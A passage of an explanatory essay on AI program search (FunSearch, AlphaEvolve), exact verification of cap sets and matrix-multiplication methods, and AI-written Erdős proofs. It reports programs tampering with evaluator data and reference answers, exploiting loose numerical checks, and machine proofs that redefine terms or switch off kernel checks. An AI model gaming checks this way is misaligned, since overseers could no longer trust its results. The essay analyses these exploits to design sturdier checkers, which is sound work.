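1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those that score well and those that are short, and puts them in a prompt with the better one second.
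2. A language model writes a third version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores what it builds. It discards programs that crash, take too long or return invalid output.
4. The surviving programs join the pool from which later prompts draw.

The pool consists of several separate populations. Every four hours the system wipes the worse half and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving population, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea. The model had learned from a large body of code, but the researchers did not train it on their problems. They think it used little context about the mathematics and mainly supplied varied, working code with an occasional good idea. Their results took about a million attempts.

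Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) present their system as a much stronger successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch rewrote 10 to 20 lines. It also uses better language models and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. It often evolves a program that searches for an object instead of one that builds the object directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds.

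### A set with no three points in a line

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, which concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. Coordinates are added modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0 and 4 as 1. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate. Equivalently, no three lie on a line, if a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side.

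In two dimensions the grid has nine points. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, as one can confirm by adding up all four possible triples:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0). Adding any of the five remaining points would complete a line, so the set would no longer be a cap set. For example, adding (2,2) gives (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

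The problem is to find the largest cap set in a given number of dimensions. Mathematicians know the answer only up to six dimensions, where it is 112 points. Eight dimensions contain 6,561 points, and there are far too many possible sets to try. One way to make a large set is to combine smaller ones. Pairing each of the 112 points in six dimensions with each of the four points above gives a cap set of 448 points in eight dimensions, and more complicated combinations give larger ones. FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than any previously known, without being told how to combine smaller sets. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large. Alexander Novikov, who worked on both systems, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected FunSearch to do so well, because its models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

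The language model wrote only a priority function, which gives every point a number. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. As long as the skeleton runs as written, the result is a valid cap set whatever numbers the function returns.

Checking the published set is quick. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one other point, so a checker takes each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, works out the third point and confirms that the set doesn't contain it. This proves that a cap set of 512 points exists in eight dimensions, but not that 512 is the maximum.

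### The symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c points, the nth root of c measures the growth per dimension, and the limit of these roots is called the capacity. A cap set of 4 points in two dimensions gives 2, and one of 112 points in six dimensions gives about 2.196. The new set of 512 points in eight dimensions gives about 2.181, so it does not improve the lower bound on the capacity.

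To raise the lower bound, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch found one with 12 coordinates that raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and saw that it handled the coordinates in four groups of three, and that rotating the values within any group didn't change the priority it gave a point. They checked the admissible set itself and found the same symmetry.

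They guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and limited the next search to them, which made the search space much smaller. FunSearch soon found a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 coordinates, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound is still 2.756. The first program's result could be accepted without understanding the program, but reading the program led to a better one.

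### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the answer combines a row of the first matrix, A, with a column of the second, B. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top right entry is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The usual method takes two multiplications for each entry, or eight in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Adding them and expanding the brackets gives:

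a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

This is the top right entry. The other entries use these products and the remaining five. Strassen's method always multiplies with the a's on the left and the b's on the right, so it also works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which order matters. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by splitting each into four 2 × 2 blocks therefore takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

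The AlphaEvolve team began with a standard program that guesses coefficients and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve altered how the program starts, adds random noise and measures error. One change, labelled "hallucination loss", replaces some coefficients with random values to encourage exploration. The resulting program found a way to multiply complex matrices, whose entries may involve the square root of −1, in 48 multiplications.

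The check is the same as for Strassen's method, only longer. Each of the 48 products multiplies a sum of entries from A by a sum of entries from B, so expanding it gives terms of the form ab. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible terms and 16 entries in the answer, so there are 4,096 coefficients to compare. In a correct method, 64 of them are 1 and the rest are 0. If they all match, the method works for every pair of complex matrices, including those never tested.

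Saving one multiplication matters because the saving repeats at every level when the entries are blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels give about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The count leaves out additions, so, like AlphaDev's instruction counts, it does not measure speed.

### The record and the claim to be first

Novikov and colleagues call the method the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting after 56 years. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes Strassen's algorithm as "previously known as the best in this setting". The qualifier "in this setting" is needed because other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found one with 47 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues mention others in a footnote and exclude them because they do not extend to larger matrices. The familiar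 ones depend on ab equalling ba, a rule that does not hold when a and b are blocks.

Even within this setting, AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that someone had previously announced a similar result. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) analyses a second complex method with 48 multiplications, and its results imply that this second method is not AlphaEvolve's in another form.

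The use of complex numbers was also a practical drawback. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so using AlphaEvolve's method on two 4 × 4 matrices of real numbers could take as many as 144. Anyone who had set the task to multiply such matrices with less computation would have received a record but no saving, which is close to gaming under the divergence test. Novikov and colleagues acknowledged this limit and claimed the record for complex matrices.

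Dumas and colleagues removed it within weeks. For suitable matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

because V and its inverse V⁻¹ cancel. One can therefore transform the inputs, run the 48-step method on them and undo the change at the end. This alters the fixed coefficients but not the number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a choice that leaves only fractions, so the method works for any kind of number that can be divided by 2. The catalogue of matrix algorithms at the University of Lille now publishes this version in a form that a computer can read.

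*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* adds that the fractions need only powers of two as denominators, but that no transformation of this kind gives a method with only whole numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improves the accuracy of the rational method. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve's methods as starting points. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reaches lower counts for neighbouring sizes, such as 66 multiplications instead of 67 for multiplying a 2 × 6 matrix by a 6 × 7 one.

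The best known method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices still uses 48 multiplications, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists reaching 47 as an unsolved problem. The true minimum could be much lower, since *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives the proven range as 34 to 48.

### Why the route does not matter

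Anyone with the list of 48 products can check that the method is correct by expanding them, without trusting the language model, the evaluator or Google DeepMind. This works even though the search replaced coefficients with random values, and it doesn't depend on who found the method first. If the model had copied the method from an obscure paper, DeepMind would lose the credit, but the method would still be correct.

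Outside help does not affect whether a solution is correct either, though it matters when judging how much an AI can do alone. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, one of which asked for the smallest possible set of a certain kind. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it that the best known size was possible, it found sets close to that size almost at once and eventually matched it.

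This kind of check also avoids the problem that a result may not hold when conditions change. Measurements of the ST5 antenna applied to one orbit, and measurements of Thompson's circuit applied to one chip at certain temperatures. A cap set has no operating conditions, and any conditions on a multiplication method, such as being able to divide by 2, are part of the theorem.

Program search also produces results that are measured on samples rather than checked exactly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to find rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On one type of simulated data with 5,000 items, the best standard rule used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more. The new rule also did well on larger problems than the ones it had evolved on. Anyone can repeat these measurements, but the rule might do worse on a different mix of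 items, and no algebraic check can settle how it would perform in a particular warehouse.

### Programs that interfered with their evaluator

The final check protects the reader, but during the search the evaluator decides which programs survive by running code that a language model has just written. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that this makes program search especially prone to reward hacking, perhaps more so than evolving simpler objects.

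Some FunSearch programs changed data that the scoring code relied on, and one altered the stored reference answer that the evaluator compared with the program's output. Others returned a type of value that the scoring code wasn't written to handle, such as complex numbers where it expected ordinary ones. Still others produced degenerate objects, such as lists of identical vectors, which triggered special cases in the scoring. Complex numbers were an exploit here, but AlphaEvolve's 48-step method used them legitimately because its task involved complex matrices.

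The skeleton for cap sets guarantees a valid set only if the evolved function cannot interfere with it. It is safer for the evolved program to output only plain data, such as a list of points, and for a separate program that it cannot access to check that data. The checker should make no assumptions about its input. For a cap set, it should confirm that every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and count only distinct points before it looks for lines. Writing the checker separately from the evaluator also makes it less likely that both contain the same mistake.

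### Answers that are nearly right

Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of solving the problem. One cause was a check that tested a condition only at separate points, when the problem required it to hold everywhere.

Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.32)(x − 0.38) passes, with a value of 0.0016 at both 0.3 and 0.4, but it is −0.0009 at 0.35. If negative values improve the score, a search will tend to find functions that dip between the test points. A finer grid makes the dips smaller but doesn't rule them out.

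A stricter test accounts for how fast the function can change. This function's slope is never steeper than 1.3 on the interval, and no point is more than 0.05 from a test point, so the function can fall at most 1.3 × 0.05 = 0.065 below a tested value. Requiring a value of at least 0.065 at every test point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative on the interval. This function fails the stricter test, as do some functions that are never negative. Alternatively, the researchers can allow only functions that cannot be negative, such as squares, much as FunSearch's skeleton allowed only valid cap sets.

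Small numerical errors can cause a similar problem in matrix multiplication. Suppose the task is to compute two quantities, a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, with as few multiplications as possible. Doing this exactly takes three. But for a small number ε, two products almost suffice:

- P = a₀b₀
- Q = (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁)

Then (Q − P)/ε = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁. The last term is an error that shrinks with ε. With a₀ = 2, a₁ = 3, b₀ = 5 and b₁ = 7, the right answer is 29. Setting ε = 0.001 gives 29.021, and ε = 0.000001 gives 29.000021. An evaluator that accepts any answer within 0.001 of the right one would count the second result as evidence of an exact two-step method, although none exists.

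The same trick works on 4 × 4 matrices. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* reports that methods with 46 multiplications can come arbitrarily close to the right answer, although nobody knows an exact method with so few. A search whose evaluator tolerated small errors could therefore have appeared to beat AlphaEvolve's record by two multiplications. Novikov and colleagues guarded against this by rounding every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. In the small example, rounding turns ε into 0, so the trick fails.

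Epoch AI's checker for a 47-step method is even stricter, accepting only whole numbers and fractions and rejecting all decimals, even 0.5. A method that needs the square root of −1 must refer to it as a solution of t² + 1 = 0, so that the checker can calculate with it exactly.

However, exact scores can be poor guides for a search. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of those that touched, because it also rewarded small steps in the right direction. Layzell rewarded the strength of any signal for the same reason, and the search produced radios. It is safer to search with a smooth score and use the exact test to decide what counts as a solution.

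Not every property can be tested exactly. Novikov and colleagues let a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, and Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the flaws that AlphaEvolve exploited. Even with an ordinary evaluator, stating the problem properly can take many months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent that long discovering hidden constraints and the scoring that best steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

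### Claims about infinitely many cases

A cap set or a multiplication method is a finite list, but some mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, which no program can check one by one. Georgiev and colleagues faced this problem with Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set lies in a grid like the one for cap sets, but with arithmetic modulo a prime number p, and must contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

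AlphaEvolve looked for a single construction that worked for many primes at once. In three dimensions, it found one for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with this number of points:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53 of the 125 points in the grid, which matches a direct count. Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, derived formulas of this kind along with proofs, and the researchers compared the formulas with the true sizes for several primes. Agreement on several primes is good evidence for a formula but does not prove it for all primes, so for one construction they used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument into a formal proof that a computer can check line by line.

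These checks could not be completed in four dimensions. There was no exact formula for the size to compare with the counts, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand. The construction came from the same search as the three-dimensional one, but readers have to rely on mathematicians having followed a long argument correctly.

The same difficulty affects *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), which concerns how the number of operations needed to multiply n × n matrices grows as n increases without limit. Strassen's method needs roughly n to the power 2.807 operations and the 48-step method n to the power 2.792. The best theoretical methods have much lower exponents but are useful only for enormous matrices. Proving an upper bound on the exponent for these methods involves putting a large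 set of numbers into formulas that contain logarithms, whose values are rarely exact fractions. A checker therefore cannot require exact fractions, as Epoch AI's does. It has to calculate limits on the rounding error and confirm that the bound holds even in the worst case. The reader also has to trust the theorem that connects the formulas to matrix multiplication.

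## Machine proofs that answer the question as written

A direct calculation can show that a cap set is valid, but most open questions in mathematics need a proof. AI systems now write many such proofs, often in a form that a computer can check. The check rejects almost all faulty proofs, but a system can still pass it by answering the wrong question.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange it looks.

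Someone still has to write the statement in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0. A person who states the theorem for natural numbers without excluding 0 has written something false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept a one-line disproof, which would be valid but have no bearing on Fermat's claim. The Lean statement is the specification, and the intended outcome is an answer to the question the mathematician had in mind.

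Cheating is also possible in machine proofs, much as some FunSearch programs altered their evaluator's data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how a submission can prove a theorem that merely resembles the right one, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's checks. The paper uses a checker called Comparator, which blocks all of these. It holds a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions, requires the submission's versions to match exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Comparator cannot check whether the trusted copy expresses what people meant.

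### Problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, which listed 1,179 problems by early 2026. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle proved it within hours.

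The problem concerns sets of whole-number bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether, for any such set, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers, at most one per base, whose digits in their own base are all 0 or 1. For example, 25 = 12 + 5 + 8, where 12 is 110 in base 3, 5 is 11 in base 4 and 8 is 11 in base 7.

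A number with only 0s and 1s in base d is a sum of different powers of d, counting 1 as a power. So the question is whether every large number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each base's powers used at most once. A known result, Brown's criterion, settles it. If the powers are listed in increasing order, with 1 appearing once for each base, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries.

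To see that the condition holds, let x be the next entry. For each base d, the list already contains every power of d below some power dᵉ that is at least x. Those powers add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1, and x is at most one more than the sum before it. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the sums before each entry are 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 17 and 26.

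Erdős had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li. In that version, the powers of each base d start at dᵏ, for any chosen k of at least 1, so 1 is not available. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. With k = 1 and bases 3, 4 and 7, the usable powers are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. No selection of them adds up to 15, 17 or 18, but the conjecture is that every large enough number can be made. Brown's criterion fails at the first power, because 3 is more than one larger than 0, the sum of the powers before it.

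### How mathematicians classed the result

*Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, reported the proof on 30 November. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before everyone got excited, somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct and that nobody had already solved it. About two and a half hours later, Bloom answered that Aristotle's proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. However, it was the easier of two versions, and the proof did not appear to address the harder one.

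Alexeev had not misrepresented the problem. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, he described his Lean statement as faithful to a strengthening of the conjecture on Bloom's page. That page followed two problem collections that Erdős published in 1997, and the discrepancy was between those collections and the 1996 paper. Mindplex also quotes Terence Tao, who wrote that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and called the result a solution to a "weaker version of the problem".

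Nobody can now ask Erdős which version he meant in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős meant the hard one and miswrote it. As evidence against this guess, Bloom noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its four authors had overlooked it.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from its library of formal statements, now lists the versions separately. It marks the version with the 1s as solved by Alexeev using Aristotle. It names Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li as the proposers of the version without the 1s and lists no solver for it.

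### Fifty correct answers to the wrong question

There are other cases like Problem 124. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and people graded them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
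| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) addressed something other than what Erdős meant. Most often, Aletheia used a different but valid meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the conventions that Bloom's site uses. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem too easy. Feng and colleagues found it harder to work out what a problem meant, and whether the literature already answered it, than to check the proofs. They add that formal verification cannot help with either difficulty.

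Their most instructive case is problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, or infinite sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed so that no two joined points match. In a stronger form of the problem, Erdős asked for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity), but in which any n points include at least a fixed share of n points with no two of them joined. Another Google DeepMind model produced such a graph with a share of one quarter, and the team repaired one step of the proof.

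The graph has more than ℵ₁ points, and outside experts told the team that the intended problem also limits the graph to ℵ₁ points, so it doesn't qualify. Erdős stated the problem correctly in 1982 and again in 1995, but a second paper from 1995 contained a flawed version, which the site copied accurately. The flaw was harder to notice than the one in problem 124 because the answer was not trivial.

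Translating a problem into Lean can also introduce errors. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting such an error. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that, for problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle formalise the proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits.

### A problem solved as intended

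Problem 1051 concerns an increasing sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … and the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + … Erdős asked whether the sum must be irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers, if the sequence grows fast enough. Fast enough means that, from some point on, the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ stays above a fixed number greater than 1.

The sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, in which each number is the square of the one before, meets the condition because every such root is 2. Its sum is 1/2⁶ + 1/2¹² + 1/2²⁴ + …, which in binary has 1s at places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on. The gaps between the 1s keep widening, so the digits never settle into a repeating pattern and the sum is irrational.

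Aletheia's proof covers every sequence that grows this fast. Suppose the sum equals a fraction p/q. Let Rₙ be what remains of the sum after the first n − 1 terms, and let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers in the sequence. Multiplying Rₙ by q and Pₙ clears every denominator, so q × Pₙ × Rₙ is a positive whole number and must be at least 1. But if aₙ grows like L to the power 2ⁿ, then Pₙ grows roughly like L to the power 2 × 2ⁿ, while Rₙ shrinks like 1 divided by L to the power 3 × 2ⁿ. So q × Pₙ × Rₙ shrinks towards zero, which is a contradiction. Much of the proof shows that a sequence with a rational sum would have to grow at one such steady rate.

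The original answer had a minor error, giving a strict inequality where equality was possible. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and one of Feng's co-authors, formalised the solution in Lean. He and four others then generalised it with further help from Google DeepMind's models. Nobody has disputed the reading of the question. Feng and colleagues call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild interest, and judge that none of their five new solutions would make a research paper by itself. The other eight of their 13 answers turned out to be for problems already solved in the literature.

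A proof assistant does not check for earlier solutions either. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that a language model had solved problem 333 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price had more success in January with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system.

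Problem 1196 mattered more to mathematicians. It concerns the possible size of primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Price used a chatbot to find the solution but says he lacks the training to verify such proofs, so he and Barreto looked for mathematicians who could. Alexeev, Barreto, Price, Tao and four others wrote the resulting paper, which Bloom lists among the site's comments in *Erdős Problem #1196*.

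### Fair solution or empty one

Whether the proof of problem 124 is gaming depends on what the question was for. If the aim was to answer the question in the 1997 collections, Aristotle reached the intended outcome. The site listed the problem as open, the proof is valid, and nobody tampered with the wording. Finding out how easy the problem was also had some benefit. One participant in Nguyễn's thread argued that Aristotle had left a list with a higher proportion of interesting problems. When Bloom built the site, he similarly hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones.

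The opposite view is that mathematicians pose such questions to learn something, and a short application of a known criterion teaches them very little. Bloom considered the solved version comparable to competition problems and doubted that anyone, including himself, had thought seriously about it. Feng and colleagues call their own 50 misdirected answers "mathematically meaningless".

The first view is right about the proof, and the second is right about its value. Reporting a proof of the easy version as the solution of a problem open for 30 years is misleading, because readers will take it for a proof of the 1996 conjecture. If the goal was to prove that conjecture, the result satisfies the specification without reaching the intended outcome. The 2020 definition requires no intent to deceive, so it applies even though Erdős himself probably made the slip. Problem 480 is easier to judge,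 because the faulty Lean code stated a question that no mathematician wanted answered.

In the same thread, Joseph Myers suggested rewriting the statement to keep the intended idea but exclude the easy argument. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised wordings for the problems behind their 50 answers. A misdirected proof can therefore be useful as a test of a problem's wording.

### Fixing the questions in advance

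Ambiguous wording also affects counts of solved problems. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 formally stated open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems, only four of which they regard as unambiguously resolved. One of the others, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may not approach a single value, so there are several kinds of density. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open.

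Their benchmark, built for the research institute Epoch AI, fixes the questions before any system tries them. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. When a problem could be read in several ways, he chose the reading that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. Google DeepMind's library supplied 50 of the formal statements. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness.

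Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved two, proving problem 126 and disproving problem 74. The other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, but this did not count because the attempt cost $405. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five conjectures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

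These five results are well checked, because Comparator accepted the proofs and an expert on the problems had approved the statements before the proofs existed. Mathematicians still need to understand the results, and a formal theorem can leave out information they want. Problem 1 asks how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ for suitable n, but the proof doesn't show how large n must be.

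In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of graph could need infinitely many colours even if it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are always enough for such graphs if they are close enough to needing only two. The Lean theorem establishes only that some threshold for "close enough" exists, although the argument appears to give a specific one. Adamczewski and Bloom call their summaries placeholders because human experts have not yet "digested" the proofs.

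### OpenAI's larger claims

OpenAI's claims outside this benchmark have received varying scrutiny. In May 2026 the company announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined human version. Others improved on the result within weeks. People outside the company have checked the result, and there was never any doubt about what it meant.

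In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, some with Lean proofs. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through this release. Astra solved five of the 17 in Epoch's own attempts, so at most 12 depend on work done elsewhere. Comparing each Lean theorem with the statement fixed in August and rerunning the proof through Comparator would be a strong independent check on the solutions in OpenAI's release, but Epoch AI does not report having done this.

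Those conjectures make up a tiny part of the release. A Lean proof of one of the other results is good evidence that its formal statement is true, but somebody who knows the field still has to compare that statement with the claim in the manuscript. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need ordinary refereeing, which will take a long time for hundreds of papers. Until then, most of the 722 will not have been verified by anyone outside the company.

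On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof that it can, along with a Lean formalisation. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours formalising it. As of 10 September, neither independent experts nor the Clay Institute had confirmed the result, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

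With a Lean proof, outsiders can trust the manuscript's conclusion without following all 166 pages if they confirm that the formal statement and its definitions describe the Clay problem. That is much less work than checking the proof, but it can still be technical. In the thread about problem 124, Buzzard pointed out that Lean's mathematical library lacked the definitions needed even to state another of the seven prize problems. For fluid flow, the statement has to specify what counts as a smooth flow, what happens far away and which quantities stay finite, and a mistake in any of these could turn it into a different problem.

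By 22 September, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct. The claim is probably true, but it should be treated as unverified because a journalist's summary of expert opinion is no substitute for a published review.

The mathematicians NPR interviewed were less satisfied with what they had learned. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations, hoped that a deeper understanding of the problem would lead to new tools for studying complicated flows and better models of turbulence. A correct proof answers the Clay Institute's yes-or-no question, but James Maynard of Oxford said that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from this one. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study of 67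 problems, thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

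## Goals reached by means nobody had ruled out: a fusion reactor and an airline booking

A machine proof can be valid and still fail to answer the question people had in mind. In other cases, an AI system achieves what people asked for, but by a method they would have ruled out if they had thought of it. For example, a neural network kept the plasma in a fusion experiment steady but strained the machine, and a language model changed a passenger's flight on a ticket that did not allow changes.

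### Holding a plasma steady

Physicists study nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the stars, in machines called tokamaks. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes a tokamak as a doughnut-shaped vacuum surrounded by magnetic coils. The coils keep a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Martin Riedmiller, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the TalkRL Podcast in 2023 that the plasma is unstable by itself. Unless something keeps correcting the magnetic field, the plasma touches the wall, loses its energy and damages the vessel.

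Engineers normally calculate in advance which coil currents should produce the plasma they want. Separate feedback controllers then correct the plasma's height, its distance from the centre and its electric current, and another program estimates its shape and adjusts the coils again. The method usually works, but each new shape takes a lot of engineering.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network. They tested it on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, whose chamber is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. The network takes 92 magnetic and electrical readings and sets the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second.

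The network learned in a simulator because time on the machine was scarce. According to Riedmiller, an experiment lasted one or two seconds, and the team could make two or three more attempts that day before waiting another week. The simulator treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits and calculates the plasma's shape from the balance between magnetic force and pressure. It leaves out some physics, such as how heating changes the distribution of pressure inside the plasma. Riedmiller worried that the network would find a solution that worked only because of such gaps.

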